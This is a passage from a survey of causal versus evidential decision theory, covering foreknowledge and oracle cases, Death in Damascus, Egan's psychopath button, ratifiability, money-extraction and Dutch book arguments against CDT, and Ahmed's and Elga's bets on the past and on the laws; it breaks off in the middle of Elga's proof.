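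But the agent has already heard the announcement, while in the model with the arrow removed, the announcement changes with the option she considers. She needs a rule for combining the intervention with the evidence from the announcement she heard.

With ordinary evidence, it makes no difference whether an agent conditions on the evidence before or after intervening. A gambler's inclination to play a particular machine, for example, is not an effect of the machine she finally chooses. Setting her choice leaves the probability of the inclination unchanged, so she gets the same answer in either order. The answers can differ when the evidence is about an effect of the choice.

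Gallow illustrates this with a story about Christmas presents. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal, and each of you is equally likely to have the toy. You will put a sticker on one of the gifts, which won't affect who opens which gift. An oracle then tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Suppose the toy is worth 1 to you and the coal 0, and you initially think you are equally likely to put the sticker on either gift.

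An orthodox causal decision theorist first conditions on the oracle's message. This leaves two possibilities, each with probability 0.5. Either you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own gift, or your sister has it and you will put the sticker on hers. Moving the sticker would not move the toy, so both options have an expected utility of 0.5.

Hitchcock, whose general case for treating choices as interventions appeared earlier, reverses the order. He intervenes on the choice first and then conditions on the evidence e:

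P(o | do(A=a), e) = P(o and e | do(A=a)) ÷ P(e | do(A=a))

If you put the sticker on your own gift, the toy is still equally likely to be in either gift. You then learn from the oracle's message that it is in yours, so this option has an expected utility of 1. By the same reasoning, putting the sticker on your sister's gift has an expected utility of 0.

Gallow argues that a causal decision theorist should reject this result, because you control how confident you are of having the toy but not who has it. Suppose your sister were choosing instead, and could pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. If you could see inside the gifts, you would think she was wasting her money, whichever gift held the toy. This is the same kind of argument as the one about the friend who can see inside the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an evidentialist will find it no more persuasive here. Gallow assumes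 that putting the sticker on your gift would not cause Santa to have given you the toy, but John Roberts argues in an unpublished paper that it would.

The example also counts against Glymour and Meek's proposal that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about whether choices are interventions. Suppose both sides agree that placing the sticker is an intervention. After hearing the oracle, you would still find it better news to learn that you had intervened to put the sticker on your own gift, although doing so would achieve nothing. Gallow concludes that the two sides disagree about how to choose, not just about whether choices are interventions.

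Hitchcock's order gives a more attractive answer in a case about time travel. Andy Egan imagined an agent who can go back to the Library of Alexandria just before it burned down and either take a fleet of fire engines to save the whole library or steal a single book. Historical records show that the library burned. Suppose that, ignoring the records, the fire engines have a 50% chance of success and the theft has a 90% chance, and that the whole library is worth 100 and one book 1. The expected values are then 50 for the fire engines and 0.9 for the theft. But if the agent sets each option and then conditions on the whole library not having survived, the fire engines are worth 0 and the theft is still worth 0.9. Egan argued that she should steal the book.

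### The fallen door

Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, accepts that foreknowledge should influence choices but finds a flaw in Hitchcock's order. In one of his cases, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar picks one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random. He will break down the door if necessary and take whatever he can. An infallible crystal ball shows you that your front door will be lying on the ground tomorrow. You must decide whether to kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little.

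Suppose a burglary is worth −1,000 and a sore foot −5, and only you or the burglar could knock the door down. In Hitchcock's order, you set your choice first. If you kick the door, it will certainly fall, so the crystal ball gives you no further information and the probability of a burglary remains 0.1%. If you don't kick it, only the burglar can explain the fallen door, so the probability of a burglary is 100%, and kicking the door therefore seems far better.

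Yet kicking the door has no influence on which house the burglar picks. The state of the door is a common effect of the kick and the burglary, and learning about a common effect can make causes that were independent correlated. Stern compares this to the case of a woman who has food poisoning after eating at two unconnected restaurants. If she learns that lunch was safe, she should suspect dinner more. An agent who conditions on an effect of her choice can introduce the same kind of correlation between the choice and something she cannot affect, even if the choice is an intervention.

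Stern therefore changes the way the agent updates. Instead of conditioning on the fact that the door will be down, you condition on an intervention that puts it down:

P(o | do(A=a), do(E=e))

This cuts the arrows from the kick and the burglary to the door. The fallen door is then no evidence about either, and the probability of a burglary is 0.1% whether or not you kick.

The following table adds the orthodox method, which conditions on the fallen door before intervening. It assumes you start out 10% confident that you will kick, so the probability that the door falls is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, and the probability of a burglary given the fallen door is 0.001 ÷ 0.1009, or about 1%.

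| Method | Probability of burglary if you kick | Probability of burglary if you don't | Expected utility of kicking | Expected utility of not kicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, then intervene (orthodox CDT) | 1% | 1% | −14.9 | −9.9 |
| Intervene, then condition (Hitchcock) | 0.1% | 100% | −6 | −1,000 |
| Intervene on the choice and the evidence (Stern) | 0.1% | 0.1% | −6 | −1 |

Orthodox CDT and Stern's rule both recommend leaving the door alone, and by the same margin: the 5 units you would lose by getting a sore foot. Stern takes no stand on whether this choice is right. He claims that a causal decision theorist should make it, and that someone who treats choices as interventions needs his rule to reach that choice.

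The rule is an odd way to respond to evidence. You learned only that the door will be down, but the rule has you deliberate as if it will be down for reasons unrelated to you and the burglar. Stern agrees that you should not believe this. He defends using it in deliberation with a stronger version of the idea he takes from Ramsey, that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of everything the agent already has evidence about. He admits that his rule departs from the standard Bayesian practice of conditioning on what one has learned, and that this could start a new argument against CDT.

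The departure matters if you have another precaution available. Suppose you could move your valuables out of the neighbourhood tonight at a cost of 50, and you decide about this and the kick together. Stern's rule gives the burglary a probability of 0.1%, so moving your valuables would save only 1 unit on average, and the rule recommends leaving them at home. But if you are not going to kick the door, the crystal ball has shown you that a burglar is coming. An orthodox causal decision theorist who becomes confident that she won't kick also becomes confident of a burglary, and she moves her valuables. Someone who follows Stern's rule can reach the same result by first deciding whether to kick the door. The state of the door is not an effect of moving the valuables, so she can then condition on it in the ordinary way. The rule's advice therefore depends on whether she makes one decision or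 two, which is a weakness.

Foreknowledge can also be incomplete. In the Alexandria case, the records show that the whole library was not saved, but not whether one book was. Stern suggests conditioning on an outside influence that rules out saving the whole library without determining which of the other outcomes occurs. There are several ways to divide the remaining probability among those outcomes, and he leaves the choice of method for later work.

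### Does foreknowledge raise a new problem?

Lewis thought that foreknowledge was much more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT. He thinks orthodox CDT gives the right answer in the sticker case. Other cases show that some versions of the theory miscalculate the effects of an option.

Suppose someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 for heads, and an oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. If CDT used the coin's objective chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and you would have to accept a bet that you knew you would lose. Gallow solves this by holding fixed everything that is causally independent of the choice, including how the coin will land and not just its chance of landing heads. The bet is then worth −$50. An agent who works with a causal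 graph gets the same value if she includes the coin's result as a variable and conditions on the oracle's message before intervening, because no arrow leads from the bet to the coin.

Harder cases arise when the oracle predicts something that the choice does affect. A pauper who has heard from the oracle that he will survive a battle must decide whether to spend his savings on armour, and CDT's advice depends on how likely he thinks he is to buy it. Gallow regards this dependence as a real problem, but an old one, since Death in Damascus has the same feature without any oracle.

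Gallow and Stern disagree most sharply about a smoker who hears from an oracle that her lungs will blacken. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. Stern thinks it is clear that she should smoke if she enjoys it, because her lungs will blacken in any case. Hitchcock's method yields the same answer. Gallow replies that she knows her lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken *whatever she does*. He stipulates that nothing except smoking blackens lungs, so the oracle has in effect predicted that she will smoke. If she smokes and dies of cancer, a friend who saw it happen would rightly say that her choice killed her. If she finds herself refraining, she should conclude that the oracle was mistaken or that she misremembers the message.

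This reply depends on the stipulation, which Stern did not make. If other things often blacken lungs, the smoker may be right to think that refraining would not save her lungs. Whether she is right depends on how the prediction comes true, which the oracle's message does not specify.

Gallow's other objection to Stern's rule is harder to answer. In the example, you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Under the rule, you evaluate both options as if an outside intervention makes you $100 richer. Taking $1 then seems just as good as taking $100, so the rule permits you to take the $1. The rule cuts the arrows into the predicted event, which removes the only reason to prefer one option to the other. Orthodox CDT does not have this defect, because it still counts how each choice affects the amount you receive.

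Stern's work is also useful when there is no oracle. Suppose a medical test shows that a smoker's lungs are already black and will stay that way. She finds a published causal model in which smoking and a certain gene each blacken the lungs, and the gene also protects against cancer. The model has no variable for the present state of the lungs, so she enters her result under "lungs will blacken", which is an effect of smoking. If she now sets her choice and then conditions on this entry, not smoking seems to make it more likely that she has the protective gene, which gives her a spurious reason to stop. Stern's rule avoids this mistake, and so does adding a variable for the present state of her lungs, which her choice cannot affect. She can then condition on the test result as usual and still use it as evidence about the gene.

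## What if an option's value depends on how likely the agent is to take it?

CDT's advice to the pauper who might buy armour before a battle depended on how likely he thought he was to buy it. The same problem can arise without an oracle or a causal loop, even if the agent knows the whole causal graph. CDT evaluates each option using the agent's current probabilities for the things it cannot affect. If one of those things is a forecast of the agent's own choice, its probabilities for that forecast change as it makes up its mind.

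### Death in Damascus

The standard example, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theorists, is the traveller who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo while Death waits in the city he has predicted. Suppose his predictions are right 90% of the time whichever city she chooses, and ignore the cost of the journey. Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo is then

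0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This is also her chance of surviving in Damascus. Her chance of surviving in Aleppo is 0.9 − 0.8p.

| Credence that she will go to Aleppo | Chance of survival in Aleppo | Chance of survival in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

If she is fairly sure that she will stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks much safer. But once she decides to leave, she has reason to think Death foresaw it, so Damascus looks safer. The options tie only when she thinks she is equally likely to stay or leave (p = 0.5). An evidentialist is indifferent because she gives herself a 10% chance of survival in either city, whatever p is.

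The graph has the same shape as in Newcomb's problem, where the value of each option also depends on the agent's confidence about what it will do. But here the ranking of the options changes with that confidence, while in Newcomb's problem it stays the same.

### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published cases in which, unlike the traveller's choice of city, one option seems clearly wrong, and he claimed that CDT recommends it. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

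Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and leaving things as they are at 0. Suppose 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of people who would not. Paul is initially almost certain that he won't press, so he gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath. Pressing cannot make him one, so its causal expected utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and CDT seems to recommend it. But if he presses, he is probably a psychopath and about to die. His expected utility conditional on pressing is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5.

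In another case Egan built the same way, a woman is deciding whether to shoot her rival, and most people who would shoot have a brain lesion that also makes them miss, with terrible consequences. Paul's choice reveals whether pressing is a good idea. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers could say that the choice revealed something about the opaque box, but that taking both boxes was better whatever it contained.

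Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb cases do not already refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. An evidentialist can accept this and reject CDT because of both kinds of case. The argument is less welcome to the many philosophers who want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but not press the button in Egan's case.

### Options that survive being chosen

Richard Jeffrey, whose formula evidentialists use, suggested a test for options before Egan's cases appeared. A ratifiable option is one that still looks best once the agent is confident of choosing it. To test option a, the agent first conditions on choosing a, and then uses those new beliefs to calculate what each option would cause. The option passes if, for every alternative b,

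Expected utility of do(A=a), given that the agent will choose a ≥ expected utility of do(A=b), given that the agent will choose a

Jeffrey wanted to bring his evidential theory into line with CDT in cases like Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent confident that it will take one box would expect $1,000 more from taking both, so only taking both is ratifiable.

The test rules out pressing the button, because once Paul is confident that he will press, pressing looks terrible. It also rules out leaving the button alone, because once he is confident that he will do that, pressing looks good again. Neither city is ratifiable for the traveller. An agent that accepts only ratifiable options therefore has nothing to choose in these cases, which are the ones where it needed help.

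### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have developed versions of CDT that, like Skyrms's model of deliberation, let the agent recalculate as its confidence in each option changes. Paul's first calculation favours pressing, so he becomes more inclined to press and more worried that he is a psychopath. Let b be his credence that he will press. The probability that he is a psychopath is 0.01 + 0.94b, and pressing is worth

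10 − 110 × (0.01 + 0.94b) = 8.9 − 103.4b

This reaches 0, the value of not pressing the button, when b is about 8.6%. At that point, he gives himself a 1 in 11 chance of being a psychopath and has no reason to become more or less inclined to press. The traveller's beliefs likewise settle at p = 0.5.

Schwarz uses this idea to answer Egan. He thinks CDT recommends pressing only in a superficial sense, because a rational agent in Paul's position would end up undecided and unsure whether he was a psychopath. Ahmed treats this answer as an alternative to CDT and argues that it is untenable.

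Paul still has to act, and Arntzenius has him settle on a mixed decision, which gives each option a probability, here about 8.6% for pressing. But a mixture's causal expected utility is the average of the utilities of the acts in it, so CDT can never rank the mixture above the best of those acts. At the settling point all mixtures tie, including the one that never presses. Joyce separates what CDT requires Paul to believe from what it requires him to do. Paul must reach the settled beliefs, but he may then take either option, because they have equal causal expected utility.

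On Joyce's view, then, Paul is permitted to press. If he does, he should immediately become about 95% confident that he is going to die. A causal decision theorist can reply that Paul took all the evidence he had into account before acting. This is a better defence than insisting that he should press, but it will not satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition that pressing is forbidden.

Deliberation can also settle in more than one state. Suppose the predictor is a friend instead of Death, and the traveller wants to be in the same city as him. A meeting is worth 10 to her in Aleppo and 5 in Damascus, and his predictions are also 90% accurate. If p is her probability of going to Aleppo, then going there is worth 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) and staying in Damascus is worth 5 × (0.9 − 0.8p). Aleppo is better if p is above about 0.29. If she starts at p = 0.2, she becomes steadily more certain of staying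 in Damascus and ends up with an expected value of 4.5, although settling on Aleppo would have given her 9. Schwarz considers whether every settled state is rationally acceptable, or only those an agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best ones. He prefers the last answer, which gives Aleppo here, but it requires a way to compare states as well as acts.

### Revised theories

Other philosophers changed the formula, hoping to keep CDT's advice about smoking while also advising Paul not to press the button. Dorothy Edgington proposed in 2011 that the agent should weight each consequence by the probability that the act will cause it, given that the agent performs the act. If Paul presses the button, he is probably a psychopath, in which case pressing will cause his death, so he should not press. But smoking does not cause cancer in the lesion example, so the smoker should apparently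 go on smoking.

In *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, Mohajeri (2023) argues that the proposal is EDT in disguise. He uses a smoking example in which a common cause makes the probability of cancer 60% given smoking and 20% given quitting. A long life is worth 10 and the pleasure of smoking 1. One possible consequence of smoking is therefore a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking does not shorten the life, but it does provide the pleasure, so it helps to bring about the combination. That consequence gets a weight of 0.6, and a long life with the pleasure gets 0.4:

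Smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

An evidentialist would get these figures. Edgington herself calculated 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting, by asking only whether smoking causes the short life and whether quitting causes the long one. Mohajeri shows that she could have got 1 and 10 by picking out other parts of the consequences. He reports that Edgington agreed in an email that her calculation was not a proper way of averaging.

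Mohajeri's second argument does not depend on whether an act that causes only a minor part of a consequence brings about the whole. Edgington weights each consequence by the probability that the act brings it about, given that the agent performs the act. This cannot be higher than the probability that the consequence occurs, given the act. The probabilities of the consequences occurring add up to 1, so if any of Edgington's weights is lower, her weights add up to less than 1 and the result is no longer an average of the consequences' values. Her formula therefore either agrees with EDT or fails to give a proper expected utility.

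In Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory (2013), the agent compares each option with a benchmark for each possible state of the world, such as the average value of the options in that state. The agent then averages these differences using evidential probabilities and chooses the option with the highest score. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the average of the two options whether or not the million is there, so it scores higher than taking one. With the figures above, pressing the button is 50 below the average if Paul is a psychopath and 5 above it if he is not, so pressing scores −47.25. Leaving the button alone scores −4.45, so the agent leaves it alone.

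The theory seems to give the popular answer in both cases, but using a plain average creates a new problem. Suppose Paul gets a third option, worth −1,000 if he is a psychopath and 0 if he isn't. This terrible option lowers the average for psychopaths so much that pressing now scores about 254, while leaving the button alone scores about 0.4. A benchmark theorist therefore needs a way to exclude options that nobody would seriously consider. Mohajeri considers Rachael Briggs's and Robert Bassett's criticisms of the theory successful.

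### When the agent knows its own strategy

Suppose an agent chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act, and a random draw then selects the act. Once deliberation has settled, EDT and CDT allow the same strategies if the following assumptions hold.

1. The agent knows which mixed strategy it will use.
2. Nothing except the strategy directly influences the act, so the rest of the world has no connection with the random draw except through the draw's effects.
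3. Every act has at least some tiny probability ε.
4. The agent gives an act more than this minimum only if the act has the highest expected utility by the agent's own theory.

The reason is the same as for an agent that knows all the inputs to its decision. The strategy is the act's only direct cause, so once the agent knows its strategy, learning which act it performs gives it no further information about anything earlier. Both theories therefore assign every act the same expected utility, and the fourth assumption allows the same strategies under both. The third assumption prevents the division by zero that acts with zero probability would cause. This argument is related to the tickle defence, but the agent needs to know only how likely it is to perform each act, not which desires or beliefs are responsible.

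Suppose, for example, that the predictor in Newcomb's problem can read the agent's strategy but can't foresee the random draw that picks its action. An agent that knows it will take one box with probability 0.99 is confident that the opaque box contains the million. If the draw selects both boxes, that is no evidence that the opaque box is empty. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more even by the evidential calculation, so this strategy violates the fourth assumption. Both theories allow only the strategy of taking both boxes as often as possible.

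This result does not apply to Death in Damascus as described above. If the traveller uses a fifty-fifty strategy and Death can see only the strategy, Death will be right half the time. To be 90% accurate at p = 0.5, he must have information about the draw itself, which violates the second assumption. EDT then gives the traveller a 10% chance of survival in each city, while CDT gives her 50%.

The agent must also evaluate acts rather than whole strategies. A strategy of taking one box is good evidence that the predictor has filled that box, so an evidentialist choosing between strategies would pick it, but a causal decision theorist would not if the prediction had already been made. A critic can therefore see the result as a reason to reject the fourth assumption rather than as a reconciliation of the two theories. The requirement that the agent know its strategy exactly is less of a problem,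 because the difference between the two calculations shrinks as the agent's knowledge of its strategy improves.

### An offer that loses money

Egan's case relies on an intuition about what Paul should do. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent loses money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. The seller and the buyer both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer cares only about expected money and cannot choose at random.

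Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains $3 unless she predicted that he would buy it, so it contains money with probability 1 − p₁, and the second does with probability 1 − p₂. These probabilities add up to 2 − p₁ − p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money, and its causal expected value is at least

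0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Refusing is worth nothing, so a buyer who follows CDT buys a box. But whichever box he buys, the seller foresaw it with probability 0.75 and left it empty. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT gives both boxes this value and recommends refusing.

None of the three options is ratifiable. If the buyer is confident of taking the first box, the second is worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 to him. If he is confident of refusing, both boxes are worth at least that much. Further deliberation may leave him equally inclined towards each box, but each still seems worth at least $0.50, so he buys one. Unlike Paul, who could still leave the button alone after deliberating, the buyer cannot end his deliberation by refusing.

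This differs from doing badly in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer loses money he could have kept by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that other people have a reason to set up the scenario, since they can make money from it.

### Can the buyer escape?

A causal decision theorist may doubt that anyone could make such an offer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, raises the possibility that the scenario is unrealisable but leaves the question open. A seller who is right only 55% of the time about which box the buyer takes can still make money if she puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Most people are predictable to some extent, even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly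 won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

If the buyer had a coin, he could toss it to choose a box. The seller would then predict no better than chance, and the buyer would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never makes him prefer the coin to the better box, and if he were indifferent, adding one cent to the first box could make him prefer that box. A seller who can see him toss the coin could also empty both boxes when he does. Tossing would then cause him to lose his dollar, so he would go back to choosing without the coin.

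Others may try to change the theory, for example by letting the buyer have several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. If the first box is probably empty on one of his distributions and the second is probably empty on another, each purchase has a negative value in the worst case, and he refuses both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this change promising. The drawback is that he turns down both of the seller's boxes even though he can tell from the rules that at least one contains $3, since the seller never predicts more than one purchase.

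### A certain loss

A Dutch book is a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn their offer into a Dutch book by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. At that point he knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. He therefore pays and loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

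A defender of CDT can point out that agents often want different things at different times. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists would pay to commit themselves to taking one box before the predictor examines them, and afterwards they take both. If both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would likewise pay to commit herself to one box before she looks inside, and then take both once she has looked. But the causal decision theorists change their minds after losing their influence over the prediction, and the evidentialist changes hers after seeing the money. Nothing relevant happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. He just treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict on Monday and as a choice on Tuesday.

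He could avoid paying on Monday by following whatever plan he would have committed to at the start. However, this does not help if the only decision is on Tuesday, and it has odd results elsewhere. Whether he takes one box in Newcomb's problem could depend on whether he had decided to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined him, because that trivial decision would give him an earlier starting point.

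The post *Dutch-Booking CDT* constructs a similar trap for the traveller in Death in Damascus. As she chooses a city, she can buy a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. With her beliefs settled at p = 0.5, she expects a net gain of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she buys it. Once she has acted, she expects to survive with probability 0.1, and the bet is worth only 0.3 to her. She then sells it for 0.5, so she loses 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

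The post concludes that an agent's causal expectations should match its evidential ones for any act it has a real chance of taking. A commenter objects that offering a bet can change which act is best, and so change what the act is evidence for. The author replies that the bets can be small enough to avoid this, which makes the guaranteed loss small too. The author later replaced the post with a revised argument. Another commenter suggests that the agent might treat being about to act as new evidence, reconsider, and never finish deliberating, in which case it would avoid the guaranteed loss only by failing to choose.

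### A fourth condition?

These cases suggest adding a fourth condition to the three in the first section. The same option should have the highest causal expected utility however confident the agent is of choosing each option. Newcomb's problem and the smoking example satisfy this condition, but Death in Damascus, the psychopath button and the two-box offer do not. A weaker condition would require only that some option be ratifiable, but the case of the traveller who wants to meet her friend satisfies that, and she can still settle on the worse city.

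Schwarz denies that CDT needs such a restriction, because he thinks CDT is right that Paul should be undecided. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also denies that Egan's case is a counterexample. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, instead explains people's intuitions by their dislike of risk. He discusses a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which an agent can take a sure $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them, and a predictor tries to leave the chosen box empty. CDT never recommends the $40, since one box must have an expected value of at least $50. Solomon argues that people prefer the $40 because they dislike risk, which was a problem for theories of expected utility long before CDT. He thinks the same dislike may explain part of the reaction to the psychopath button. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, however, it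 cannot explain why the buyer should refuse both boxes, because they stipulate that he is indifferent to risk.

Oesterheld and Conitzer object to the condition. Adopting it amounts to saying that CDT was never meant for such cases and that testing it on them is unfair. They reply that their offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists have always treated as a case their theory gets right, and that a predictable agent facing the seller still needs to know whether to buy.

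## What if the outcome depends on facts outside the causal model?

The seller with the two boxes was sometimes wrong, so the buyer could have made any purchase regardless of the seller's prediction. In other bets, the fact that decides the payoff also allows the agent only one action. The second condition requires everything the agent cares about to be inside the causal model, and whether it excludes such bets depends on what "inside the causal model" means.

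### Three readings of the condition

The weakest reading requires only that the graph contain a variable for the outcome. A stronger reading also requires that the agent's act be able to affect that variable. A third reading excludes any outcome that depends on the laws of nature, the whole past of the universe, or the truths of logic and mathematics.

The act does not have to be able to affect the outcome. In the smoking example, the agent cares about cancer but cannot affect it, and the calculation correctly gives cancer a probability of 0.2 under both options. If the model could include only things under the agent's control, it could never show that an option makes no difference.

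Taken literally, the third reading is also too strong. Someone can bet on a coin that landed an hour ago, and a physicist can bet a colleague that a certain particle exists. CDT handles both bets easily, because the agent can take either side whatever the facts are. The difficulty arises only when the facts the calculation holds fixed rule out one of the options.

The method therefore needs a variable for everything the agent cares about, as it does on the weakest reading. Each option must also be possible together with everything the calculation holds fixed. Schenone similarly assumed that the agent regards every combination of the variables' values as possible.

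### Betting on the past

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes two bets that break this requirement. In the first, Betting on the Past, you must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

You can't affect the past, so a causal decision theorist gives P the same probability, q, for both options:

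Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is worth 9 more than Bet 2, whatever q is. But if the past causes you to take Bet 2, you will take it. So taking Bet 1 means that P is false and you lose 1, while taking Bet 2 means that P is true and you gain 1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at -1 and Bet 2 at 1, and recommends Bet 2.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment makes the example more exact by supposing you are certain of determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time determine everything that happens at other times. P is then the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws together entail that you take Bet 2. Bob can settle the bets without knowing anything about yesterday, because he collects 1 from everyone who takes Bet 1 and pays 1 to everyone who takes Bet 2.

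This is a harder case for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers can argue that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both. Here, a friend who knows that P is true may say that you would win 10 if you took Bet 1, but P entails that you won't take it. The argument for Bet 1 depends on two of the four results in the table, both of which cannot happen.

### Betting on the laws

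In Ahmed's second case, Alice is highly confident of L, a deterministic system of laws, and has to affirm or deny it in print. Being right is worth 1 to her and being wrong is worth 0. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

CDT's answer depends on what would have happened if Alice had chosen differently. On Lewis's account, the past would have been the same until just before the choice, when a small violation of the actual laws, which he called a miracle, would have led to the other option. If L is true and Alice affirms it, L and the past entail that she affirms it. If she had denied it with the same past, L would have been false and her denial correct. By the same reasoning, if L is true and she denies it, L would have been false if she had affirmed it. The values are as follows, assuming that if L is false, it would have been false whatever she wrote.

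| Actual situation | Value of affirming L | Value of denying L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

Denying L is never worse than affirming it, and it is better if L is false. Suppose Alice is 95% confident of L and 90% confident that she will affirm it if it is true. Affirming then has a causal expected utility of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and denying has 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905, so according to CDT she should deny a theory she thinks is almost certainly true.

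### Why cutting the arrow fails

In a graph of the first bet, an arrow runs from the past to your act, and the laws provide the rule that determines the act. P describes the result of that rule. An intervention deletes the rule but doesn't change the probability of P. The new model therefore gives probability q to a situation in which you take Bet 1 even though the past and the laws guarantee that you take Bet 2.

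Deleting the rule is harmless in most decisions, because nothing the agent values depends on whether its act followed from earlier events in the normal way. In Bob's bets, however, nothing else matters. The bet on the laws is no easier to represent, because L implies that every event follows from earlier ones by its rules, while an intervention produces an act that doesn't. If the modeller holds L fixed, the model describes a world that both obeys L and breaks it. If the modeller instead lets L become false whenever Alice departs from what the past required, the model implies that she can affect the laws of nature.

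In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz describes the underlying problem. An agent cannot causally affect the past or the laws of nature, so it seems right to hold both fixed. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail what the agent will do, so nobody can hold both fixed and still vary the choice.

One solution is to let the past vary instead of the laws. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that if determinism is true, then had you acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been different. Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a version of CDT using such conditionals gives Ahmed's preferred answers. If you had taken Bet 2, the past would have been one that led you to take it, so you would have won. Ahmed objects that such a theory relies on a non-causal dependence.

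Kment shows that if we let the past vary, the same difficulty arises in a different case. Suppose the slip of paper contains a complete description of the world's state yesterday, and says that this description and the laws of nature together entail that you take Bet 2. The description on the paper is fixed, so if the laws would have been the same whatever you did, the statement would have been equally true or false whatever you did. It therefore has the same probability for both options, and Bet 1 again comes out ahead by 9, although anyone who takes it loses 1.

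### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that no "suppositional" theory is compatible with both of two claims that people attracted to CDT want to accept. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, rationality requires you to say that the theory is true. The second is that rationality requires you to take both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's, where taking two boxes causally dominates taking one. A suppositional theory evaluates an option by the probabilities the agent has on the supposition that it takes that option. Such theories include EDT, which supposes by conditioning, and CDT, which supposes by intervening or by considering what would have happened.

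Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof using two problems in which an agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. She is confident of D, a deterministic theory. H is the proposition that the initial conditions of the universe were among those that, together with D, entail that she raises her hand. So if D is true, she raises her hand if and only if H is true.

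| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Wins a prize if D is true | $1,000,000 if H is true |
| Keep hand down | Wins the same prize if D is false | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 in any case |

The first problem is a bet on the laws. The second has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the initial conditions in place of the forecast. Answering yes to both questions means raising the hand in the first problem and keeping it down in the second. P_raise denotes the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_down denotes those on the supposition that she keeps it down. The proof, slightly rearranged, has five steps.

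1. The first problem favours raising the hand only if P_raise(D) is greater than P_down(not D).
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true too. So P_raise(D) is at most P_raise(H).
3. The second problem must favour keeping the hand down even if the extra prize is much smaller than $1,000. This requires P_raise(H) to be at most P_down(H).
4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So P_down(H) is at most P_down(not D).
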